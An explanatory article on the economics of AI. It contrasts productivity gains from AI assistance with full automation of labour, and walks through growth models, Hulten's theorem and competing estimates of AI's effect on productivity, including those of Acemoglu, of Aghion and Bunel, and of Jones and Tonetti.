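# Labour productivity gains from AI and full automation of labour: why they lead to different outcomes

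## Productivity, automation and the sources of lasting growth

Artificial intelligence (AI) can raise an economy's output by making workers more productive while firms still need them, or by doing the work itself, so that firms no longer need people for it. Growth economics, which studies why output rises over decades, treats these as different processes with different long-run results.

Two hypothetical engineering firms illustrate the difference between productivity gains and full automation. The first gives its ten engineers an AI tool that makes each of them twice as productive. It now produces the work of twenty, and its output stays at that level until it hires more engineers or finds a better tool. In the second firm, machines can do all the engineering, and profits pay for 10 per cent more machines every year. Its machines initially do the work of ten engineers, so it lags behind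 the first firm for seven years and overtakes it during the eighth. After 25 years its machines do the work of 108 engineers, and after 50 years the work of more than 1,100.

The illustration leaves out customers, materials and every other part of the business except engineering, any of which could halt the expansion. Still, one firm has a gain of a fixed size, while the other has an input it can buy more of with its proceeds.

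### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain, where capital means machines, buildings, software and other lasting equipment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates the difference with three firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day with shovels. Bob's two workers dig the same distance with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight employees, so the two firms have the same total factor productivity once the machine's cost is counted as an input. Carlos has the same number of workers and the same excavator as Bob but digs a mile and a half a day. His total factor productivity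 is therefore half as high again, perhaps because he schedules the work better.

Bob's case matters most for AI. His labour productivity is high because a machine does what eight people would otherwise do, and his two remaining workers need not be any better at digging than Alice's ten. Labour productivity can therefore rise whether AI helps workers or replaces them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a first estimate that US labour productivity outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, compared with average growth of 2.2 per cent a year since 1947. That figure alone does not show whether any contribution from AI came from helping workers or replacing them. If machines did everything, hours worked would be zero and output per hour would be undefined.

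### Assistance, automation and full automation

It is better, then, to look at tasks. AI assists with a task when a person still does it, but faster or better. Automation moves the task from people to machines or software. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives examples from well before AI, such as combine harvesters taking over threshing and industrial robots taking over spot-welding in car plants. In its model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes the cheaper way to do it.

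The line between assistance and automation depends on how finely one divides the work. A spreadsheet assists an accountant by automating the adding up. Jones and Tonetti argue that a computer can raise a worker's productivity and wage by doing some of the tasks in a job, even though it does not make the worker better at the tasks still done unaided. Much of what looks like assistance with a job is therefore automation of some of its tasks. The person remains necessary as long as at least one essential task has not been automated.

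Full automation of an activity means that machines can do every task in it, even if people still do some of them. The activity might be the production of goods, AI research or the whole economy. It is important to specify which, because fully automating only goods production or AI research would leave people necessary elsewhere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether AI could speed up its own development, uses "automatability" for the point at which AI can match human researchers' technical improvements at equal cost. Firms might keep employing people past that point because new methods spread slowly or because regulation requires it.

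### The production function

Economists describe how inputs become output with a production function. The most common one, the Cobb–Douglas function, is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. A is the level of technology, or total factor productivity. If A doubles, the same machines and workers produce twice as much. The exponent a is between zero and one and determines how much capital matters relative to labour.

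Each exponent is an elasticity, which here means the percentage change in output caused by a 1 per cent change in that input. If a, the exponent on capital in K^a, is one third, 1 per cent more capital raises output by about a third of a per cent, and 1 per cent more labour raises it by about two thirds of a per cent. Because the exponents add up to one, doubling both inputs doubles output.

If markets are competitive, each input earns a share of income equal to its exponent, so workers' share of output is a rough guide to 1−a. In the third quarter of 2026 that share was 53.0 per cent in US business outside farming, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported as the lowest since its series began in 1947. The other 47 per cent overstates a because it also includes land rents and the profits of firms with little competition. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek,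 2023), a review of the growth models, uses a capital share of 33 per cent in its arithmetic, and one third is a reasonable value for illustration.

The same formula can also be interpreted in terms of tasks, an approach that Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, take from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira. Output requires a list of tasks, each weighted by its importance. One unit of labour does one unit of a task until firms automate it, after which one unit of capital does it instead. Grouping the tasks done by machines and those done by people gives the function above, apart from a constant, where a is the combined weight of the automated tasks. If three of ten equally important tasks are automated, a is 0.3.

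Assistance and automation therefore enter the formula in different places. A tool that makes every worker 10 per cent more effective acts like 10 per cent more labour. Automating a fourth task raises a from 0.3 to 0.4. Automating all ten tasks raises a to one, and L drops out of the formula.

The Cobb–Douglas form assumes a particular value for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the tasks left to people are hard to do without, this assumption overstates how easily machines can replace people.

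### Inputs that output can buy

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines an input as accumulable if reinvesting output can increase its stock. Capital is accumulable because an economy can turn some of the steel and chips it produces into machines that make more steel and chips.

Labour does not qualify, at least in modern economies. A richer country can train its people better, admit immigrants or persuade more adults to take jobs, but it cannot order another hundred million workers from a factory. Recent US figures show the contrast. Business spending on equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Hours worked outside farming grew at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent. (Spending is what firms add to their equipment,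 so the stock of equipment grew far more slowly than 21.8 per cent. But firms could decide to add to it, and they did.)

In *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek describes the pre-industrial age as one in which land was scarce and labour was reproducible, since the population could grow until it reached the limit that the land could feed. Machines and steady technical progress then made labour the scarce input, and its scarcity drove wages up. Living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since. Korinek suggests that AI and robots could make labour reproducible again.

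If a country keeps accumulating machines while its workforce and technology stay the same, its growth eventually stops. With a at one third, doubling output takes eight times as much capital, which needs about eight times as much repair and replacement. Upkeep eventually absorbs everything the country invests. Trammell and Korinek conclude that as long as machines are not close substitutes for people, lasting growth needs technology that makes each hour of labour more productive. The developed world has improved such technology by about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

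### Level effects and growth effects

With a at one third, the tool that makes every worker 10 per cent more effective raises output by about 6.6 per cent at once. Firms then invest out of the higher output, the capital stock catches up, and the gain settles at 10 per cent. After that the economy grows at its old rate. This permanent rise in output without faster long-run growth is called a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate.

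The table starts from an economy with output of 100 that grows by 2 per cent a year. It compares a one-off gain of 10 per cent, taken in full at the start for simplicity, with a rise in growth from 2 to 3 per cent.

| | Start | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent growth | 100 | 121.9 | 269.2 |
| 2 per cent growth, with a one-off 10 per cent gain | 110 | 134.1 | 296.1 |
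| 3 per cent growth | 100 | 134.4 | 438.4 |

After ten years, the one-off gain and the faster growth have brought the economy to almost exactly the same size, so its size at that point is a poor guide to which of them has happened. After fifty years, the one-off gain still adds 10 per cent to the size of the economy, while the faster growth adds 63 per cent.

The distinction between level effects and growth effects is less clear in practice. A tool that improves every year produces a new level effect every year, and a steady series of level effects is growth. But for AI assistance to raise growth permanently, something has to keep those effects coming at a faster rate than before.

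Automation can raise the growth rate more directly. Suppose that technology grows at rate g and the number of workers is constant. In the long run capital grows at the same rate as output, so output growth equals g plus a times output growth. Rearranging gives

output growth = g / (1−a)

Better technology raises output, and some of the extra output becomes capital, which raises output again. With g at 1.33 per cent and a at one third, output grows by 2 per cent a year. If automation raises a to one half with g unchanged, growth rises to 2.7 per cent a year.

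Firms have been automating tasks for two centuries, yet US growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones observes in *AI and Our Economic Future*. Aghion and colleagues concede that the simple model fails here, since it predicts that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen. One way to fix the model, which they credit to Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is to assume that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones, so the share of tasks that are automated hardly changes.

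Automation has nonetheless mattered for growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950, while machines and workers improved as they actually did, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost. In their model, a firm gains nothing at the moment it automates a task, because it switches when machines and workers cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because the productivity of machines at their tasks has grown by at least 3 percentage points a year more than that of people. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they dated the automation of each task using answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they describe as heroic. If the estimate is even roughly right, continued automation has helped keep growth at 2 per cent but has not raised it.

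### Where better technology comes from

All of this takes the growth of technology as given. But people produce technology through research, and economists model research much as they model the production of goods. In Charles Jones's 1995 model, the amount of new technology produced in a year depends on the number of researchers and the existing level of technology. A higher level could speed up research or slow it down, because existing technology gives researchers better tools, but earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

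The evidence favours the second possibility. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity, meaning the percentage growth that each researcher brings about, had fallen sharply across industries, products and firms while the number of researchers had risen substantially. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the 2017 draft of their paper, they reported that research productivity in the US economy as a whole had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or more than 5 per cent a year. They calculated that at that pace the country has to double its research effort every 13 years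 to keep growth in income per person constant. Jones (2025) compares this to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run ever faster to stay where she is.

The percentage growth that an idea brings is the right measure for studying what sustains growth, because a growth rate is itself a percentage. The word "harder" is more open to objection. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on the paper, asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark. The objection has some force, since a step from one billion transistors to two billion counts the same on this measure as a step from one thousand to two thousand, though it adds a million times as many transistors. By that standard, perhaps today's chip designers are not doing so badly.

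AI that assists researchers would still face this decline in research productivity. A one-time doubling of what each researcher achieves would offset about 13 years of the decline at its historical pace. After that, growth would again depend on finding more researchers, who can't be accumulated through investment as machines can. If machines could do the research themselves, firms could buy more of them, and better technology could make each one more capable. Ideas would still get harder to find, so automated research would speed up only if the machines' research capacity grew fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty.

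## How AI help with individual tasks adds up across the economy

AI already saves people time on particular tasks. To estimate what those savings are worth to a whole economy, economists usually start from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978.

### Hulten's theorem

Suppose that an economy spends 100 on producing everything it produces, and that 5 of this goes on a group of office tasks. AI then makes those tasks 30 per cent cheaper. The same office work now costs 3.5, so the economy can make everything it made before for 98.5. It can spend the remaining 1.5 on producing more, and output rises by about 1.5 per cent. Hulten's theorem generalises this. For small changes,

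gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of costs × cost saving

If AI makes several groups of tasks cheaper, the total gain is the sum of the products for each group. This gain happens only once, because a year later the office work still costs 3.5, and output rises again only if something else gets cheaper.

The formula needs no information about how the tasks fit together because prices supply it, provided that markets are reasonably efficient. A firm that gets more from the last dollar it spends on office work than from the last dollar it spends on machinery will move money into office work until the difference disappears. A dollar saved on any task is therefore worth about a dollar of output. Where monopoly or regulation stops firms from adjusting, a task's share of costs is a poorer guide to its importance.

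The theorem is exact only for very small changes, because a large fall in cost also changes how much of the task firms use. This hardly matters in the office example. Output rises by 1.52 per cent if firms cannot substitute office work for anything else, and by 1.80 per cent if they can do so as easily as the Cobb–Douglas function assumes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, compares the approximation with an exact solution for a larger change, in which firms use AI for 12 per cent of the work that people did in 2024. The theorem gives a gain of 3.2 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent from the exact solution. The error grows as gains get larger and are limited by bottleneck tasks, which are necessary but improve slowly.

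The formula gives the same result whether AI assists workers or replaces them. A 30 per cent saving on office work counts the same if clerks work faster or if software does the work alone. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the distinction affects how workers and owners of capital share the gain and how much new equipment firms want, but not the approximate gain in total factor productivity. So as long as the changes are small, this measure cannot be used to tell assistance from replacement.

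### Two estimates from one formula

Much of the disagreement about AI and productivity is over which numbers to put into the formula. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) applied it to the next ten years using four inputs. The MIT Stone Center's online comparison of such estimates, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists the values of those inputs.

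Tasks exposed to AI account for 20 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. Firms would find AI worth paying for in 23 per cent of those tasks, which leaves 4.6 per cent of the economy. There it saves 27 per cent of labour costs. Since labour makes up 53.5 per cent of the cost of the tasks, the saving on their total cost is 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the four inputs gives

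0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or a gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years. That is a little less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own reading of the evidence into the same formula:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

They estimate a gain of 6.8 per cent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The table starts from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year and replaces his inputs with theirs one at a time.

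| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Points a year after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Share of those tasks in which AI pays | 23% | 50% | 0.43 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 0.64 |
| Labour's share of the tasks' costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.68 |

The first input multiplies the result by 3 and the second by 2.2, so together they multiply it by 6.5. The size of the saving, which most experiments on AI at work are designed to measure, multiplies it by only 1.5.

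Acemoglu's exposure figure of 20 per cent comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who counted work as exposed if AI could significantly reduce the time it takes. Aghion and Bunel take their 60 per cent from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who looked at the abilities that jobs require. The 60 per cent is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume the share of GDP is similar. It also fits the formula less well than Acemoglu's figure, because AI can have an ability that a job requires without saving anyone time. But both figures date from 2023, and AI can do much more now. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites evidence that new models complete increasingly long software tasks. So 20 per cent is probably too low now, even if the case for 60 per cent was weak.

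Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on the second input. The 23 per cent comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who estimated the share of computer vision tasks (those that involve interpreting images) for which US firms could profitably use AI at current costs. Anyone who uses that figure in a ten-year forecast is assuming that AI will get no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel instead assume that computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, which would raise the share to about 50 per cent within the decade. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80 per cent. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the computing needed for a given result by two thirds each year. Firms also have to pay for reorganising work around AI, and those costs may fall much more slowly.

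The third input depends on which experiments go into the average. Customer service staff became 14 per cent more productive in their first month with an AI assistant and about 25 per cent more productive after three months. Other experiments found gains of 40 per cent for analysts and 55.8 per cent for programmers. Acemoglu averages the 14 and 40 per cent gains, leaving out the programmers because their task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel average all three groups, using the three-month figure for customer service.

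Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year when they use the lowest value they consider plausible for every input, and 1.24 when they use the highest. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) analyse 65 US industries separately in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* and get up to 0.9 points. Korinek and colleagues offer three scenarios for the years to 2030 but do not say how likely each one is. The MIT Stone Center converts these scenarios to 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year. In the highest scenario, AI affects half of the work people do, and firms use it for 60 per cent of that half.

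Acemoglu's estimate now looks low for a ten-year forecast, mainly because it holds the cost of AI constant. Still, it takes rather extreme inputs to get even 2 percentage points a year from the formula.

### Why the extra growth ends

These estimates are level effects, even though they are expressed in percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel calculate a total gain of 6.8 per cent and divide it by ten years. If they had assumed that firms take twenty years to adopt AI, the same gain would have come to 0.34 points a year. The gain ends once adoption is complete, so Aghion and Bunel describe the rise in growth as transitory. Leaving investment aside, an economy that would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year grows by about 2.7 per cent for ten years and then by 2 per cent again. It stays about 7 per cent larger than it would have been.

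Something like this happened with computers and the internet. In the data that Aghion and Bunel use, US labour productivity grew by 1.4 per cent a year from 1984 to 1995, by 2.2 per cent from 1996 to 2007 and by 1.0 per cent from 2008 to 2017. The end of the boom cannot fully explain this slowdown, because growth fell below its pre-boom rate. One explanation they mention is that a few very large technology firms came to control whole sectors and discouraged new competitors, which could happen again with AI.

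Extra investment enlarges the level effect. Take the 1.5 per cent gain from cheaper office work. If firms go on investing the same share of output, the capital stock eventually rises by 1.5 per cent too. With a, the exponent on capital, at one third, this adds another 0.5 per cent to output. Part of that also becomes capital and adds 0.17 per cent, then 0.06 per cent, and so on. The total approaches

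1.5 / (1−a) = 2.25 per cent

By the same arithmetic, Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent becomes about 1 per cent, and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 per cent becomes about 10 per cent. Each round of investment adds a third as much as the one before, so the additions shrink towards zero and growth returns to its old rate. The rounds would stop shrinking only if a equalled one.

If AI automates tasks instead of assisting with them, firms need still more capital, because machines have to do what people did. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, total factor productivity is 13.4 per cent higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI, but GDP is 32 per cent higher because of the additional capital.

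### What firms and national statistics report

Most firms have noticed little effect from AI so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Roughly 70 per cent of the firms had adopted AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

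The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, with output 0.8 per cent higher and employment 0.7 per cent lower. So about half of the expected gain would come from producing more and half from employing fewer people. Employees, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent. The executives' forecast is equivalent to just under half a percentage point a year, much closer to Aghion and Bunel's estimate than to Acemoglu's. But most of these executives have yet to see any effect, so perhaps their forecast deserves little weight.

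By Hulten's formula, large savings in experiments can amount to tiny savings in firms. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If everybody used it that much, AI would be involved in just under 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. A 30 per cent saving on that work would cut labour costs by 1.1 per cent. With labour's share at 57 per cent, total costs would fall by about 0.6 per cent, a change few executives could detect in their accounts.

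US labour productivity growth has picked up, but Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the pickup came before the current wave of AI. Productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, though by only 2.1 per cent over the full year. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports, from the same official release, that growth has averaged 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, against 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. The increase of 0.7 percentage points is almost exactly what Aghion and Bunel expect from AI, but ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Carollo and colleagues judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far, although they expect it to become large.

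Other economists disagree about how much of the recent growth is real progress. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. On that measure, labour productivity had grown by 0.2 per cent in a year, while the official figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 was an annual rate of 1.8 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because one figure covers a year and the other a single quarter, but the gap is wide.

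Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, is more positive. He told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019. He thinks that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI well, that others have become temporarily less productive after hiring people to experiment with it, and that most have barely started. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, attributes none of the labour productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 to total factor productivity, which he calculates fell in 2026. Labour productivity has grown faster since he spoke in July, but his calculation could still be right, because the equipment firms have been buying can also raise output per hour.

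Official statistics will not soon show how much AI raises productivity. The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) explain in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. Their main model links AI with higher productivity, but the result depends on how they set the model up. Ordinary revisions to the statistics are also large compared with AI's estimated effect. Mutikani reports in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* that the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised second-quarter growth from an annual rate of 1.4 per cent to 2.1 per cent. This revision changes growth over the full year by nearly 0.2 percentage points, more than twice what Acemoglu estimates AI adds each year. The evidence so far makes a large effect before 2026 unlikely, but it does not show whether Acemoglu's forecast or Aghion and Bunel's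 is more accurate, because both cover a decade that has only just begun.

### New products and faster research

Hulten's formula counts savings on things the economy already does. AI might matter more by creating new products or speeding up research, and Aghion and Bunel note that their estimate leaves out the production of ideas. There is some evidence that this omission matters. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), their later article on US firms, reports that the gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. They also find that measured gains lag behind the ones executives perceive. The executives may be too optimistic, or the usual measures may miss some of what AI does.

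The formula can account for improvements in quality, because a better product at the same price is equivalent to a cheaper one. If AI lets a call centre solve a fifth more problems on the same budget, the cost of solving each problem falls by a sixth. The formula can also treat research as one more task. If research takes 3 per cent of an economy's spending and AI makes it 30 per cent cheaper, the direct effect is a one-time saving of 0.9 per cent of total spending.

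The formula gives no weight to a completely new product, however much people come to value it, because the product's share of costs was zero before it existed. Economists can repeat the calculation each year with updated shares, but this captures only later savings on the product and misses the benefit of its introduction.

A related problem is that spending on research understates what the results are worth to everyone else, because other firms can often use an idea without paying its inventor. Korinek and colleagues deal with this by adding a separate term for ideas. In their model, a lasting 1 per cent rise in research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 0.35 per cent, a value they base on the work of Bloom and colleagues. Research receives a share of GDP, so in the extreme scenario AI raises research effort by 32 per cent. This raises the level of technology by about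 10 per cent in the long run, but ideas accumulate slowly, and the gain by 2030 is only 0.6 per cent.

So faster research also produces a level effect if the boost to research effort happens once. Aghion and Bunel, by contrast, expect AI's contribution to ideas to raise the growth rate permanently, though they do not estimate by how much. Because ideas are getting harder to find, a permanent rise in growth would require research effort to keep growing faster than before. This might happen if automated research improved the machines that do the research. Korinek and colleagues leave out important parts of this feedback, so they consider their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

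## Why the tasks left to people limit the gain

Hulten's formula treats each task's share of costs as fixed, which is reasonable for small changes. But if AI makes some tasks very cheap, firms may spend so little on them that further savings there are worth almost nothing. How strong this effect is depends on how easily firms can substitute cheap tasks for expensive ones.

### The elasticity of substitution

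Suppose machine work becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to human work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which firms then increase their use of machine work relative to human work. If σ is one, as the Cobb–Douglas function assumes, the extra use exactly offsets the lower price and machine work keeps its share of spending. Its share rises if σ is above one and falls if σ is below one. At zero, firms need the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one steering wheel.

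A production function with many tasks and the same σ between all of them is

Y = (s₁X₁^(−m) + s₂X₂^(−m) + …)^(−1/m), where m = (1−σ)/σ

X₁ is the amount of the first task done, and s₁ is that task's initial share of costs. Output and the amount of each task start at one. If σ is below one, m is positive, so when AI makes the first task free and X₁ grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero, but the other terms keep output finite.

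Charles Jones calls the tasks in such a model "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, which was partly inspired by the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

The value of σ is probably below one. If it were one or more, an unlimited supply of a single task would be enough to make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti also point to computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that owners earn from their computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 per cent to 3.0 per cent, because prices fell faster than use grew. Studies of how firms substitute capital for labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for σ because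 the studies also pick up firms that respond to high wages by automating more tasks.

### Ten tasks and ten workers

In a hypothetical workshop, each unit of output requires one hour of work on each of ten tasks. Ten workers, one on each task, make one unit an hour. Machines then take over nine of the tasks and can do as much of them as needed. If the nine displaced workers can do the tenth task, all ten do it and output rises tenfold. If they cannot, perhaps because the task takes years to learn, output does not rise.

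When workers can move to the remaining tasks, each task automated raises output by more than the one before. Automating the first task raises output by 11 per cent, because ten workers now share nine tasks. The fifth raises it by 20 per cent, the eighth by 50 per cent and the ninth by 100 per cent. This pattern fits Jones's conclusion that growth will accelerate only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

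Fixed proportions are an extreme case. With σ at 0.3, output rises 27-fold if the workers can move to the tenth task and 2.7-fold if they cannot, because the workshop can use more of the nine free tasks to save time on the tenth. With unlimited free design and testing, for example, a welder wastes fewer hours on parts that don't fit. The gain is much larger than under fixed proportions, but it is still a level effect. Only automating the tenth task removes the limit, since the workshop can then buy more of every input it needs.

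### Steady growth with almost everything automated

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that spending tends to shift from industries with fast productivity growth to those with slow growth. The table shows this shift in an economy that needs machine tasks and human tasks in fixed proportions, where the cost of machine tasks halves every ten years and the cost of human tasks does not fall.

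| | Cost of machine tasks | Cost of human tasks | Human tasks' share of spending | Output gain over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% | |
| After 10 years | 25 | 50 | 67% | 33% |
| After 20 years | 12.5 | 50 | 80% | 20% |
| After 30 years | 6.25 | 50 | 89% | 11% |

Machines improve as quickly in the third decade as in the first, but the economy gains only a third as much from the improvement. However long machines keep improving at this rate, output can never more than double.

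Automation works against this by moving tasks from people to machines. Aghion and colleagues describe how machines' share of income falls as machines become more plentiful but rises as they take over more tasks. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and growth settles at about 2 per cent. The share of tasks done by machines approaches 100 per cent, but capital's share of income levels off at around a third. Workers still earn about two thirds of income for the very small share of tasks they continue to do.

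Growth stays steady because a constant workforce crowds onto fewer and fewer tasks, as in the workshop. If machines are plentiful, this crowding gives

output growth ≈ automation rate / (1−σ)

where the automation rate is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.4 per cent produces growth of 2 per cent.

This explanation of why two centuries of automation have not raised growth is better than the simple model's, but it holds only in a rather special case. Aghion and colleagues have to assume that automation is the only kind of technical progress. When they let technology improve in other ways too, and choose the pace of automation that keeps capital's share constant, growth speeds up. If automation is fast enough relative to investment, capital's share can reach 100 per cent.

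### What infinite software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti use the same kind of function to ask how much richer the United States would be if it had infinite software. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of GDP. With σ at one half, m equals one and the production function becomes

Y = 1 / (0.02/software + 0.98/everything else)

Infinite software removes the first term, and output rises to 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 per cent. They repeat the calculation for all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP. The table shows the results of their formula for several values of σ.

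| σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

According to Conversable Economist, cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs in Jones's published article, and the gain is again 19 per cent. The formula gives the same figure when σ is 0.2.

The 2 per cent figure is the value of having software do its current tasks perfectly. It excludes tasks that people do today but cheaper software could take over, and automating those tasks is most of what AI companies hope to sell.

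The cognitive figure also assumes that nothing else changes, so the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be 48 per cent instead of 19, with σ at 0.3 and cognitive labour at a third of GDP. If investment then raised the capital stock in line with output, the gain would reach about 170 per cent. Both higher figures are optimistic, because some of the displaced workers would be worse at their new tasks than the people already doing them. Even so, the 19 per cent is closer to an estimate of the immediate effect than to a forecast.

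### What seventy years of automation suggest

In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti try to measure how the race between better machines and further automation has gone in the United States. They have revised the paper repeatedly, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued it as a working paper in November 2026. The figures here come from the March 2026 draft unless another date is given.

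They began by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that people could in principle do and that were essential to an industry both in 1950 and today. They then asked it to estimate how far firms had automated each task at different dates. Across private business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

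With σ at 0.3, crowding onto fewer tasks should have made labour more effective by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 per cent a year. From official data on output, hours and wages, Jones and Tonetti calculate that labour actually became more effective by 2.3 per cent a year. Crowding explains all of it. Nothing remains for people getting better at the tasks they still do, or for other sources of progress, which together come to −0.1 per cent a year. (The data already allow for more schooling. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduates are than those of 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer, and suspect the answer is not much.)

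Total factor productivity nevertheless grew by 1.2 per cent a year, so the growth must have come from machines. Since capital earned 35 per cent of income on average, machines must have improved faster than people by about (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35 percentage points a year, which is 3.6 when calculated from unrounded figures. The gap was 9.5 points in the computer industry and 8.5 in retail.

These gaps are minimum estimates, because Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

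The same accounting explains why the economy would have lost 87 per cent of its later productivity growth if automation had stopped in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, against an actual 42 per cent, and further improvement would have added little to productivity. If automation had stopped in 1987, about half of productivity growth would have been lost in retail and software, 57 per cent in car making and 20 per cent in computers. These estimates are based on machines improving at their historical pace, although companies would surely have spent less on improving machines that could not take over new tasks.

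### Three futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a constant share of its output on finding ideas, which get harder to find as they accumulate. New ideas make machines much better at their tasks, but make people only 0.5 per cent better at theirs each year. As machines improve faster than people, it becomes cheaper to use them for more tasks, both in research and in producing goods. Output rises, and research spending rises with it. They call this feedback a flywheel.

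They simulate three paths, which differ only in what happens to the last few tasks:

- Machines eventually take over every task, and growth becomes explosive.
- People always do 3 per cent of tasks. Growth rises for a long time but eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve.
- The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income stays near 36 per cent while growth slowly rises.

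If machines improve at their past pace, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, and growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Whether people keep a few tasks for ever makes almost no difference to anyone now alive, because so many other human tasks limit growth first.

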